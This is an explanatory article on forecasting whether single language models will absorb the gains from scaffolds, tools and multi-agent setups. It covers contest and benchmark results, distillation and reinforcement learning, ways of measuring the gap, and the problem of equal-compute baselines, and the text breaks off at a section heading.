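# Forecasting whether a single AI model will absorb the gains of tools and scaffolds

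## What does it mean for one model to absorb a scaffold's gains?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is software around the model that calls it repeatedly, keeps state between calls, or gives it tools such as web search or a code interpreter. A model often scores higher with a scaffold than without one, and the gap is the difference between the two scores on the same tasks. Later models often reach the higher score without the scaffold. Internalization is when a single model achieves, without the scaffold, a gain that used to require it. Forecasters want to know whether today's gap predicts which gains later models will internalize.

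One example comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest with six problems. Each problem is worth 100 points and has subtasks that earn partial credit. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gave the 2025 problems to Nemotron-3-Nano, a small NVIDIA model. With one attempt per problem, it averaged 130 points. With 200 attempts, it scored 272 when the researchers kept the best score on every subtask. After they trained the model on contest problems, its single-attempt score rose to 291.

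Keeping the best of 200 programs is useful mainly as a measurement, because the contest allows only 50 submissions per problem. The GenCorrect scaffold stays within that limit by working in five rounds of ten submissions. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold groups similar ones together and submits ten that differ. It then adds the judges' subtask scores and a few useful earlier programs to the next round's prompt. With GenCorrect, the trained model scored 468 points, above the gold-medal line of 438.3.

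### What "unaided" can mean

The strictest unaided condition is one forward pass, in which the input runs once through the network's layers and yields one token, with no room for written working. Testers can only approximate this by demanding an immediate answer. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, points out that an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* passes, so a tight cap on length denies the model a scratchpad but does not limit it to one pass. The prompt also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition mathematics problems right when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made it answer at once, and 51% when meaningless filler text, such as a row of numbers, came before the answer.

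A looser condition is one call with a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Chain of thought helps much more on tasks that need calculation than on tasks that need recall. It raised the score of Kurtulush's Qwen-2.5-32B from 39.9% to 93.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only from 82.0% to 84.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Nemotron's single attempt at an IOI problem also falls under this condition, and its reasoning can run to about 250,000 tokens.

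For work such as repairing a software repository, a model can do very little without access to the files, so the usual baseline is a minimal agent loop in which the model issues a command, sees the result, and repeats. SWE-bench compares models on 500 real software issues using such a loop, with only a command line. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.00% of the issues that way, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Strictly speaking, the loop is itself a scaffold, but calling that score "unaided" is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake it for what the model could do in one call.

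Whether a model has absorbed a scaffold's gain can depend on whether it is allowed to write out its reasoning before answering. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters in four boxes through a list of swaps. Qwen3-14B was right 99.7% of the time after 24 swaps when it wrote down the arrangement at every step. When it had to answer immediately, it performed at chance on four or more swaps. A scaffold that fed the model one swap at a time and carried the arrangement forward would add almost nothing to a single call with a chain of thought, but a great deal to an immediate answer.

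Papers do not always distinguish one forward pass from one call to a model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold as any algorithm that can call a base model, and says that a student model internalizes it by matching its accuracy "from one forward pass". In the paper's mathematics experiment, though, the student writes a whole transcript before it answers, so it uses one call with a chain of thought rather than one forward pass.

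### How a gain gets into a model

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, which here is often the same model inside its own scaffold. The trainers record a run, flatten it into one text, and train the student to produce such texts on its own. Gai and colleagues got 43.6% from a small model called 85 times and about 36% from a student of the same size called once, whereas the students in *Training with Harnesses* (2026) did as well or better without the scaffold. Distillation may also transfer behaviours rather than scores. The student in *Harness-Zero* (2026) showed 82.3% of the behaviours that its base model had displayed only inside the scaffold.

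Distillation also brought most of Nemotron's improvement, from 130 points to 280, but the teacher was a different and stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores about 332 points on a single attempt. It wrote 1.2 million worked solutions for Nemotron, some of which revise an earlier attempt much as GenCorrect does. So it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning the scaffold's behaviour and how much came from imitating the teacher's better programming.

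In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts rather than by copying traces. It attempts each problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Ficek and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward with 16 attempts per problem, so the model could learn from a problem only if some attempts succeeded and others failed. Repeated sampling also helps on such problems, so this kind of training should be a natural way to teach the model to solve in one try what it now solves in several. In their case, it added a modest 11 points on top of distillation.

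OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the o1-ioi model earned a rating of 1807 on the contest site Codeforces by itself, and 2214 with a hand-built program that grouped and ranked its many candidate solutions. Its successor o3, after further reinforcement learning, reached 2724 without that program. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple solution and compare its output with that of the fast one, which is part of what the hand-built program did. The model had therefore absorbed this checking strategy, but it still ran its code in an external interpreter, and on the 2024 IOI problems OpenAI still drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted 50.

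Trainers can also use a scaffold during reinforcement learning and then remove it. In *SkillScaffold* (2026), written hints about strategy helped a model complete tasks that it otherwise failed. Later in training, its success rate without the hints had risen by 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points on four benchmarks. These gains were measured on training tasks picked because the hints had helped with them, so the figures probably overstate the method's benefit.

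A larger or better trained successor may bring the gain without anyone having aimed at it. Nemotron-3-Ultra has about eighteen times as many parameters as Nano, and before any contest training it scored about 273 points on a single attempt. Nano had needed 200 attempts for its 272. (The two models differ in training as well as size, so this is a loose comparison.)

Developers see the same thing when they remove parts of their scaffolds. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish long programming jobs as its context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up, so the scaffold had to restart it with an empty context and handover notes. Opus 4.5 largely didn't rush, and the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the job into short sprints. The scaffold kept a separate planner. It also kept an evaluator, which was no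 longer needed on easier tasks but still caught faults in work at the edge of the model's ability. This is one engineer's judgement from a few expensive runs, but it does show that some scaffold parts only compensate for a model's quirk, which can disappear in the next release.

An agent can also improve without any change to its model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge stored in the model's weights from knowledge stored in reusable files or in the scaffold's control logic. Suppose a coding agent learns that a sweeping patch broke a program and a local one did not. Its developers can train the lesson into the model, save it as a note for later runs, or require the full test suite to run after every edit. Only the training counts as internalization, though a user may see the same improvement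 in all three cases.

### Passing an old score and closing one's own gap

"The next model will not need the scaffold" can mean two things. On a fixed target, the new model's unaided score has to match the score that an earlier model reached with aid. On a moving target, the new model has to close the gap to its own aided score. The contest results of Ficek and colleagues separate the two cleanly (all figures are IOI 2025 points out of 600, and unaided means one call with a chain of thought):

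| Model | One attempt | Best of 200 attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before contest training | 130 | 272 | 142 |
| Nano after contest training | 291 | 461 | 170 |
| Ultra after contest training | 304 | 505 | 201 |

The trained Nano beat the fixed target by 19 points. It fell further behind the moving target, because its own gap grew from 142 points to 170. A forecaster who predicted that training would "absorb the gain from sampling" would therefore have been right or wrong depending on which target they meant.

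Training can absorb most of a scaffold's gain on one problem while increasing its gain on a harder one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. A scaffold that makes 200 independent attempts and uses a perfect judge to pick the answer solves it 87% of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, a gain of 86 percentage points. If training raises the model's own success rate to 90%, that gain falls to 10 points. But if the same training raises the model's success rate on a harder problem from 0.01% to 1%, the scaffold's gain there grows from 2 points to 86. Anthropic's engineer came to a similar view of scaffolds in general, writing that the space of interesting ones "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves.

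### Where the gains come from

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs that a scaffold does while the model runs: it presents observations, assembles the context, controls the loop, carries out actions, stores state and verifies results. For forecasting, it is more useful to group these jobs by what the scaffold supplied that the model lacked: information, sequential steps, repeated attempts with selection, and exact execution or outside checking.

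A model can absorb stable information into its weights, up to the storage limit set by its size, but it can't absorb fresh information this way. Training on last year's data can't supply this morning's exchange rate or the contents of a private code base. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that a model's chance of guessing a tool's result falls exponentially with how unpredictable the result is, given the prompt. If the result contains 20 unpredictable bits, the chance is about one in a million, while a single tool call returns the result directly.

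How much a model can absorb of the gain from sequential steps depends a good deal on whether it can write out its steps when tested without the scaffold. If it can, it can take over the steps that a scaffold adds by making each call build on the one before. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so how much of the gain it can absorb depends on how many steps the task requires. In Xin's swap task, accuracy on immediate answers to two-swap problems rose from 9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest, while accuracy on problems with four or more swaps stayed at chance at every size.

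Repeated attempts with selection involve two steps, producing a correct answer and picking it out, and results from the 2024 IOI let us measure them separately. When o1-ioi could submit 10,000 programs per problem, it earned 362 points, so its samples included programs worth that much. Fifty random submissions would have earned 156 on average. OpenAI's selection program raised this to 213, a little more than a quarter of the way from 156 to 362. A single model could in principle absorb the gains from this source, since it already writes the right program occasionally and only has to do so more reliably. This source is also the most likely to renew itself, because of the arithmetic above.

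*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of exact execution on 40 algorithmic tasks. Models that wrote code and had a computer run it beat models that reasoned in ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points. When models wrote the code and worked through it themselves, the advantage was only 0.15 points, so almost the whole gain came from the interpreter. A model can imitate an interpreter over a short program, as the 24 swaps show, but small errors accumulate over a long one.

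Outside checking looks like the hardest case, because a judge's verdict on a program is new information that a model's weights cannot contain. GenCorrect used such verdicts to raise the trained Nano's score from 360.6 points after the first round to 468.2 after the fifth. But a model that writes a correct program on its first attempt does not need the verdict. Better models can therefore remove the need for an outside observation, at least on tasks where the answer does not depend on what is observed.

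### Three ways to forecast, and who wants the forecast

One strategy is to track the gap across successive or larger models and extrapolate. This uses the most direct evidence, but as the Nemotron figures show, the gap can widen even during rapid progress on every fixed target. A second is to estimate how many sequential steps or how much stored information a task requires, and ask whether a single model could provide that much. This can rule out absorption of some gains under a given unaided condition, but it doesn't predict when a model will absorb the rest. The third is to score past extrapolations against what happened, which tests the forecasting method itself if people recorded their predictions precisely enough.

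Developers need such forecasts because scaffolds are expensive and become obsolete. The Anthropic engineer's first full version, with its planner and evaluator, cost more than twenty times as much to run as a single agent, so a team that expects the next model to do the work without a scaffold may prefer to wait. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the obsolete restarts "dead weight" and warns that such leftovers can hold back a model's performance.

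Evaluators need these forecasts because they must judge what a model, or its near successor, may soon do alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, concluded that further development beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was low-risk, based partly on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of its "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The reliability of such a trend depends on elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and scaffolds to bring out what a model can do. METR (2026) therefore compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the commercial products Claude Code and Codex, and neither product was clearly better. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's plain agent loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally well.

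## How should the gap be measured?

Whether the gap grows or shrinks as models improve can depend on the units. Let *u* be a model's unaided success rate on a set of tasks, and *a* its success rate on the same tasks with a scaffold. Researchers have five main ways to express the difference.

| Estimator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | *a* − *u* |
| Share of remaining errors removed | (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*) |
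| Log-odds | ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) |
| Scale equivalent | *S′*/*S*, where a model of scale *S* scores *a* with the scaffold and one of scale *S′* scores *a* without it |
| Months to match | *t′* − *t*, where *t* is the date of the aided score and *t′* the date when an unaided model first reaches it |

Points, error shares and log-odds compare the same model's scores with and without tools and scaffolds, so the target changes with each model. The scale equivalent and the months measure how much more scale or time is needed before another model reaches the fixed score *a* without that help.

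Take a scaffold that always adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, and give it to three models of rising ability:

| Unaided | Aided | Gap in points | Errors removed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 | 7.5% | 1 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% | 1 |
| 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | 62% | 1 |

The scaffold's effect was the same for every model, but the apparent trend depends on the measure and on which models are compared. Measured in points, the results for the two weaker models alone would suggest that scaffolds become more valuable with ability, while those for the two stronger models would suggest that the model had absorbed most of the gain. Measured by the share of errors removed, the scaffold seems to improve as the models get stronger.

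Percentage points are the right unit for measuring how many more tasks a scaffold will get done, but they are poor for extrapolation because the gap must shrink as scores approach 100%. Claude Opus 5 already solves 97% of the SWE-bench issues in a minimal agent loop, so no scaffold can add more than 3 points there.

Log-odds are better only if scaffolds add a roughly constant amount on that scale, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) adapted item response theory, which examiners use to separate a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty. They modeled the log-odds of solving a coding task as the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. They hid the results of some model-scaffold pairs and predicted them from the remaining results, which included each model and scaffold in other pairings.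 On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions ranked a success above a failure 93.0% of the time. The figure was 85.2% for guesses based on each task's average solve rate and 94.9% for a model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted related statistical models to results from 22 agent benchmarks, but allowed each AI model to suit some scaffolds better than others. They estimated how far two scaffolds agree about the ranking of the same AI models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower figure is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.58). The conflict with Ge and colleagues' result is weaker than it seems, because much of the success in their test comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so a prediction can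 do well there while missing which model suits which scaffold. A constant gain in log-odds is a reasonable starting assumption, but it needs checking for each scaffold.

Converting average benchmark scores to log-odds can also understate a scaffold's gain. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark 4.7% of the time and the other half 95.3% of the time, for an average of 50%. A scaffold that adds 1 to the log-odds of every task raises the average only to 55.1%, which converts to a log-odds gain of 0.2. On a benchmark where every task starts at 50%, the same scaffold raises the average to 73.1%. So analysts should fit the log-odds task by task, as both of these groups did.

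### Converting a gap into scale or time

If a tenfold increase in scale raises an unaided model's log-odds by 2, a scaffold that raises them by 1 is equivalent to increasing scale by a factor of 10^(1/2) ≈ 3.2. More generally, the scale equivalent is 10^(*g*/*b*), where *g* is the scaffold's gain in log-odds and *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase in scale. The factor depends on whether "scale" means parameters or training compute. Developers who increase training data in proportion to parameters use about a hundred times the compute for ten times the parameters, so 3.2 times the parameters would take about ten times the compute.

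Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured the gap in training compute, as a "compute-equivalent gain". To calculate it, one tests a model trained with compute *C* with and without the enhancement, estimates the compute *C′* at which an unaided model would match the enhanced score, and divides *C′* by *C*. They ran no experiments and worked from published scores, which often allow only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the unaided GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the training compute, so the tools, together with light training in using them, gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20. An agent scaffold called LATS gave a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, at roughly 80 times the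 running cost. Davidson and colleagues warn that such gains depend on scale, since chain of thought tends to help bigger models more. A gain measured at one model size therefore may not hold at another.

With enough models, researchers can estimate the gap itself instead of only a lower bound. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute for a family of models, then used it to find the compute that corresponds to a given score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score of OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning, corresponded to about nine times as much training compute as GPT-4o's. Part of that gain came from longer thinking. In a similar comparison between two Claude models, Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to the training and to the extra thinking, which had multiplied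 the model's output by 10 to 20.

Converting a score into an equivalent model scale is unreliable where the curve of score against scale is flat. Suppose log-odds rise by 2 for each tenfold increase in scale. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer then raises the equivalent scale by about 5% for a model scoring 50%, but by a factor of 2.2 for a model scoring 98%. Near the ceiling, log-odds magnify noise as well as real differences, and they are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%.

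Measuring the gap in months raises a problem that also arises when estimating how far openly downloadable models lag behind closed ones. The post *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes a forward-looking measure from a backward-looking one. For scaffolds, the forward-looking measure is the time from an aided score until an unaided model matches it, which is not yet known for recent scores that no unaided model has matched. Leaving those scores out makes recent gaps look too short, because only the quickly matched scores remain. The backward-looking measure is the age of the aided scores that a new unaided model has just matched.

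A gap measured in months depends on both the difference in capability and the speed of progress. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. If the frontier had moved half as fast, the same 8 points would have equaled about eight months. An unaided model can therefore catch up with a scaffolded one sooner because progress in general has sped up, even if scaffolds add as much as before.

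### One experiment, several trends

Studies that vary both the model and the scaffold have produced conflicting evidence on whether more capable models gain more or less from scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on harder questions, while Hu and colleagues (2026) found that gains shrank with capability on software repairs. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, show that a single set of results can easily support either conclusion.

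They ran five scaffolds on 18 tasks with four models small enough for a consumer graphics card. Each task asks for specified files, such as a cleaned data set, a program or a report, and an automatic checker scores the files from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Three of the models, with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, belong to the Qwen3.5 family, and the fourth, with 3.7 billion, belongs to the Granite family. No run tests a model unaided, with a single call. The scaffolds closest to a minimal agent loop are mini-swe-agent, which offers only a command line, and pi, which offers four tools. The others are two full products, OpenCode and goose, and their own Mingbird, which checks the files before it lets the model finish.

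Mingbird had the highest average at every size. Wang and Huang had chosen goose in advance as the main comparison, and after correction for multiple tests Mingbird's lead over it held up at 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters. To find out whether the choice of scaffold matters less for larger models, they computed four measures on the 15 tasks with usable runs throughout:

| Measure | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Slope per tenfold size (95% interval) |
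|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst scaffold | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.782 | +0.198 (−0.078 to +0.476) |
| The same without mini-swe-agent | 0.533 | 0.286 | 0.791 | 0.318 | +0.011 (−0.302 to +0.257) |
| Mingbird minus goose | 0.523 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.262 | −0.195 (−0.494 to +0.100) |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.461 | 0.246 | −0.061 | 0.071 | −0.591 (−0.836 to −0.251) |

The top row appears to rise because mini-swe-agent's average score stayed low, between 0.01 and 0.28, while the best scaffold improved. Mini-swe-agent requires a command in a fixed format in every reply, and the Qwen models mostly failed to provide one. Format errors ended 15 of its 18 runs at the smallest model size and 16 at the largest. Without mini-swe-agent, the slope is close to zero.

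A ceiling on scores can instead make the gap look smaller. At 4.7 billion parameters, Mingbird and goose both had perfect scores on six of the 15 tasks, so those tasks could not show a gap between them. The gap was 0.436 on the other nine tasks and 0.262 across all 15.

The second row peaks at 0.791 and then drops back to 0.318 because the model family changes. OpenCode averaged 0.295 with the 1.9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.632 with the 4.7-billion one, but exactly zero with Granite, which is between them in size. Most of the OpenCode runs with Granite that left no files had run out of time.

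Only the bottom row has a slope whose interval excludes zero across all four models, and the best rival in that row changes with model size. On these 15 tasks, it is goose at 1.9 billion parameters and pi at the two larger sizes. Wang and Huang conclude that the decline reflects changes in the rivals rather than in Mingbird. That is a fair warning against choosing the comparison after seeing the results, but the rival's progress is the more useful result for studying internalization. Pi is a simple loop, and its average over all the tasks rose from 0.172 to 0.893 as the model grew, passing the 0.664 that Mingbird had reached with the smallest model. Measured against that fixed score, the larger model made up for the machinery that pi lacks.

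The moving target is murkier. Within the Qwen family, Mingbird's lead over goose on all available tasks went from 48 points to 22 and then 25. Converting those averages to log-odds gives 2.2, 0.9 and 2.5, which is no decline at all. (This is a rough conversion, since the scores are averages of partial credit.)

Wang and Huang also switched off parts of Mingbird to measure what each contributed. Its six checks on finished work, the feature they had designed it around, contributed 0.080, 0.117, 0.003 and −0.004 from the smallest model to the largest, and every interval included zero. A simpler rule, which blocks an action that the model keeps repeating, contributed 0.411 at the smallest size. Without that rule, the model produced no files on eight of the 18 tasks where it had produced them with the rule. In one pi run, the smallest model issued a directory-listing command 274 times, nearly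 always in identical form, until the error messages filled its context window. The same model scored 0.786 on that task in Mingbird. They tested the repetition rule only at 0.75 billion parameters, so it is unknown how quickly its contribution fades as models grow, but a trend in the total gap can clearly mix parts that fade at different sizes.

The gap also depends on how failed runs are scored. In a side experiment with Granite compressed to about five bits per parameter, Mingbird led pi by 0.329 when runs that hit the time limit scored zero, but by 0.023 when the checker scored whatever files those runs had left behind. A scorer also can't rely on a program's own report that it has finished, because 85 of the 127 runs in the main experiment that left none of the required files had ended normally.

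To get a usable slope, Wang and Huang would want rivals that score above the floor, tasks that even the largest model cannot saturate, and either two model families at every size or one family throughout. They would also want tasks written by someone else, because they built the winning scaffold, the tasks and the checker. When two human reviewers read 34 outputs with perfect scores, both marked the content wrong in eight.

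### Equal compute for the unaided model

A scaffolded run usually uses far more computation than the unaided run it is compared with, so the model might have achieved part of the gain by using the same amount of computation in a simpler way. Weak baselines were already a problem in 2023. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models a search engine or a calculator through five different strategies. Across four datasets, an unaided method, meaning one call with worked examples in the prompt and no tool, was best in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, although the tool strategies used many times more tokens.

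Earlier papers that reported steady gains from tools typically used a no-tool baseline that kept the tool strategy's prompt but switched the tool off, so the model had to make up the tool's replies. Jacovi and colleagues added ordinary chain of thought as a second baseline and found that neither was reliably better than the other. Their models had learned the tools only from a few examples in the prompt, so the result can't be extended to models trained to use tools, but the choice of baseline matters for those models too.

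The same problem has recurred with multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model debate or divide up the work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined the tables of nine studies. These included 318 comparisons of a multi-agent system with both a single call and a set of independent samples combined simply, usually by majority vote. The multi-agent system beat the single call in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat the combined samples. Most of those 53 leads over the single call were within statistical noise.

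To separate the sources of a gain, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits it into three parts:

aided − single call = (vote of *K* samples − single call) + (vote at equal tokens − vote of *K* samples) + (aided − vote at equal tokens)

Here *K* is the number of agents, and only the last bracket measures what coordination adds. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single call averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote on the five agents' answers before the debate scored 74.7%, so sampling added about 7.6 points and the debate then lowered the score by about 3.

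A debate uses more compute than the same number of single samples, because debaters reread one another's messages. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r* single samples, where *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five agents debating for three rounds made 15 calls but used as many tokens as 22 samples. They scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, while voting with the same number of tokens scored 58.1%. The uncertainty range for debate runs from 6.5 points behind voting to 3.5 points ahead.

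The baseline and the scaffold need not use exactly the same amount of compute. A gain can be credited to the scaffold only if the baseline used at least as much compute, and it can be ruled out if the baseline did at least as well with no more compute. By this test, the nine studies lean against multi-agent systems, with a pooled difference of −0.195 in log-odds. However, six of the nine were sceptical audits, so that figure should not be taken as an average for the field.

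A majority vote is technically also a scaffold, since software has to call the model repeatedly and count the answers. To stay within one call, the unaided model has to spend the extra budget on a longer chain of thought. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent of this kind with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, using models from three families. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 29.0% and a debate averaged 37.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debate 38.0%. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent designs from 500 tokens up.

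"Matched" is a safer description of their result than "outperform", the word in their title. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reads their tables as showing the multi-agent system ahead in 32 of 96 cases and behind by only 0.7 points on average. Budgets are also hard to equalise through a company's interface. With Gemini 2.5, a single agent's visible thinking stopped well short of its budget, while several calls under the same nominal budget produced more visible thinking.

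Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that messages between agents, because they are derived from the full context, cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. In symbols, I(*Y*;*C*) ≥ I(*Y*;*M*), where *Y* is the answer, *C* the context and *M* the messages. This is a bound for an ideal reader. A real model that loses track of a long or noisy context may well do better with a summary of it.

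If the gap between a model with a scaffold and the model alone closes when both use the same amount of compute, a single model may well absorb the scaffold's gains, since one longer call may do the same job. This applies only where the model can write out its reasoning, because a single forward pass can't use a larger compute budget.

### Tools, tuning, leaks and reruns

Both sides of a comparison should have the same tools, except for any tool being tested. Tong and colleagues' experiment with code is a good example to follow, because its last step changed only whether a real interpreter ran the program.

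A scaffold tuned to one model gives a misleading trend when other models use it. Mingbird was written for small models on Windows, and its prompt includes the operating system. Pi's prompt does not, and in 11 of pi's 18 runs at the smallest model size, the model wrote a Unix-style path that the shell rejected. Some of Mingbird's lead at that size may therefore come from its fit to small models on Windows. Ge and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers train models together with their own scaffolds, at which point a model's ability and a scaffold's ability may no longer simply add up.

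The remedy is to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used this design for scientific agents. Adding more tasks is a poor substitute. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed *M*/(*M* + *I*/*n*), however many tasks there are. Here *M* is the variance between models, *I* is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, with two scaffolds, infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

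Data leakage can look like internalization. If a benchmark's answers get into the training data, a later model can recall what an earlier one needed a scaffold to work out, and the gap closes without any gain in ability. Jacovi and colleagues worried that even the worked examples in prompts might have leaked, since some are widely available online, so they wrote 184 new ones. Wang and Huang wrote new versions of their tasks and froze them before the main runs.

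Single runs are too noisy to show a trend. Mingbird's average with the smallest model was 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 in three collections of runs with the same settings. Its lead over goose was steadier, at 0.508 and 0.476 in the two collections that included both scaffolds, counting only tasks where both had usable runs. To compare gaps across models, researchers should therefore run the aided and unaided conditions side by side and repeat the pair, rather than subtract an old score from a new one.

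## Does the gap shrink as models get stronger?

A larger model usually solves more tasks alone, but it may also make better use of a tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) measured both effects across a range of model sizes in *Toolformer*. They had a language model annotate web text with possible tool calls, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the annotated text so that it learned when to call a tool and what input to give it.

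They repeated this with five models, from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and three tools: a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. For the unaided condition, they ran the same trained models with tool calls switched off. The models had to answer almost immediately to get credit, because scoring generally counted only the first number or the first few words of the reply.

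The two smallest models scored about the same with and without tools. Tools began to help at around 775 million parameters, except for Wikipedia search, which also helped smaller models, perhaps because it is easier to use. The gap was still large at 6.7 billion parameters. On ASDiv, a set of school word problems, tool calls raised that model's score from 14.8% to 40.4%, and it nearly always used the calculator. Larger models scored better without tools, but they were also better at using them.

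Some simple arithmetic shows why scale can push the gap either way. Let *u* be the unaided success rate, *r* the share of the model's failures that the scaffold repairs, and *h* the share of its successes that the scaffold spoils. Then

gap = (1 − *u*)*r* − *uh*

A stronger model has fewer failures for a scaffold to help it fix, which narrows the gap, but it may fix a larger share of them, which widens the gap. Suppose the scaffold never turns a success into a failure. A weak model that succeeds 10% of the time and fixes 5% of its failures gains 4.5 percentage points. A mid-level model that succeeds 40% of the time and fixes 40% of its failures gains 24 points, and a strong model that succeeds 85% of the time and fixes 60% of its failures gains 9. Here too, the trend depends on which models a study compares.

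### Multi-agent systems on newer models

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent on 15 datasets, from code generation to travel planning. It also retested three published systems with the stronger Gemini-2.0-Flash, after earlier reports of large gains with ChatGPT. MetaGPT assigns agents the roles found in a software company, Self-Collaboration has an analyst advise a coder, and the debate system has several solvers exchange solutions through a summarizer. The unaided condition in these tests is one agent answering alone.

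| System and test | ChatGPT: alone, aided | Gemini: alone, aided | Change in gain, points | Change in gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 20.7 to 3.0 | 1.26 to 0.40 |
| Self-Collaboration on MBPP (short programs) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 16.0 to 1.2 | 0.67 to 0.08 |
| Debate on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77%, 85% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 8 to 0.8 | 0.53 to 0.15 |

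(The paper prints the first gain as 10.7 points, but the two scores it lists differ by 20.7.) The gains also shrank when measured in log-odds, so the ceiling on scores can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the decline may, however, come from a difference in who ran the tests. The ChatGPT figures come from the papers that introduced the systems, while Gao and colleagues ran Gemini themselves. They could not reproduce the benefit that the Self-Collaboration paper reported for code generation, so they rewrote the system's prompts and removed one of its three agents.

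A comparison of their own runs suggests a weaker trend. For each question, they recorded whether the team, the single agent, both or neither got it right. Both systems solved more questions with Gemini-2.0-Flash than with Gemini-1.5-Flash, but the number solved only by the team stayed roughly the same, as did the number solved only by the single agent. The gap is the difference between those two numbers, so it can't have changed much either.

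Gao and colleagues also found one large gain that persisted on the newer model. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, debate raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's score from 25.0% to 38.3%. Debate generated about 11 times as many tokens as the single agent, which did not get a matching token budget, so some of this gain may come from extra sampling.

### Repairing software and writing it from scratch

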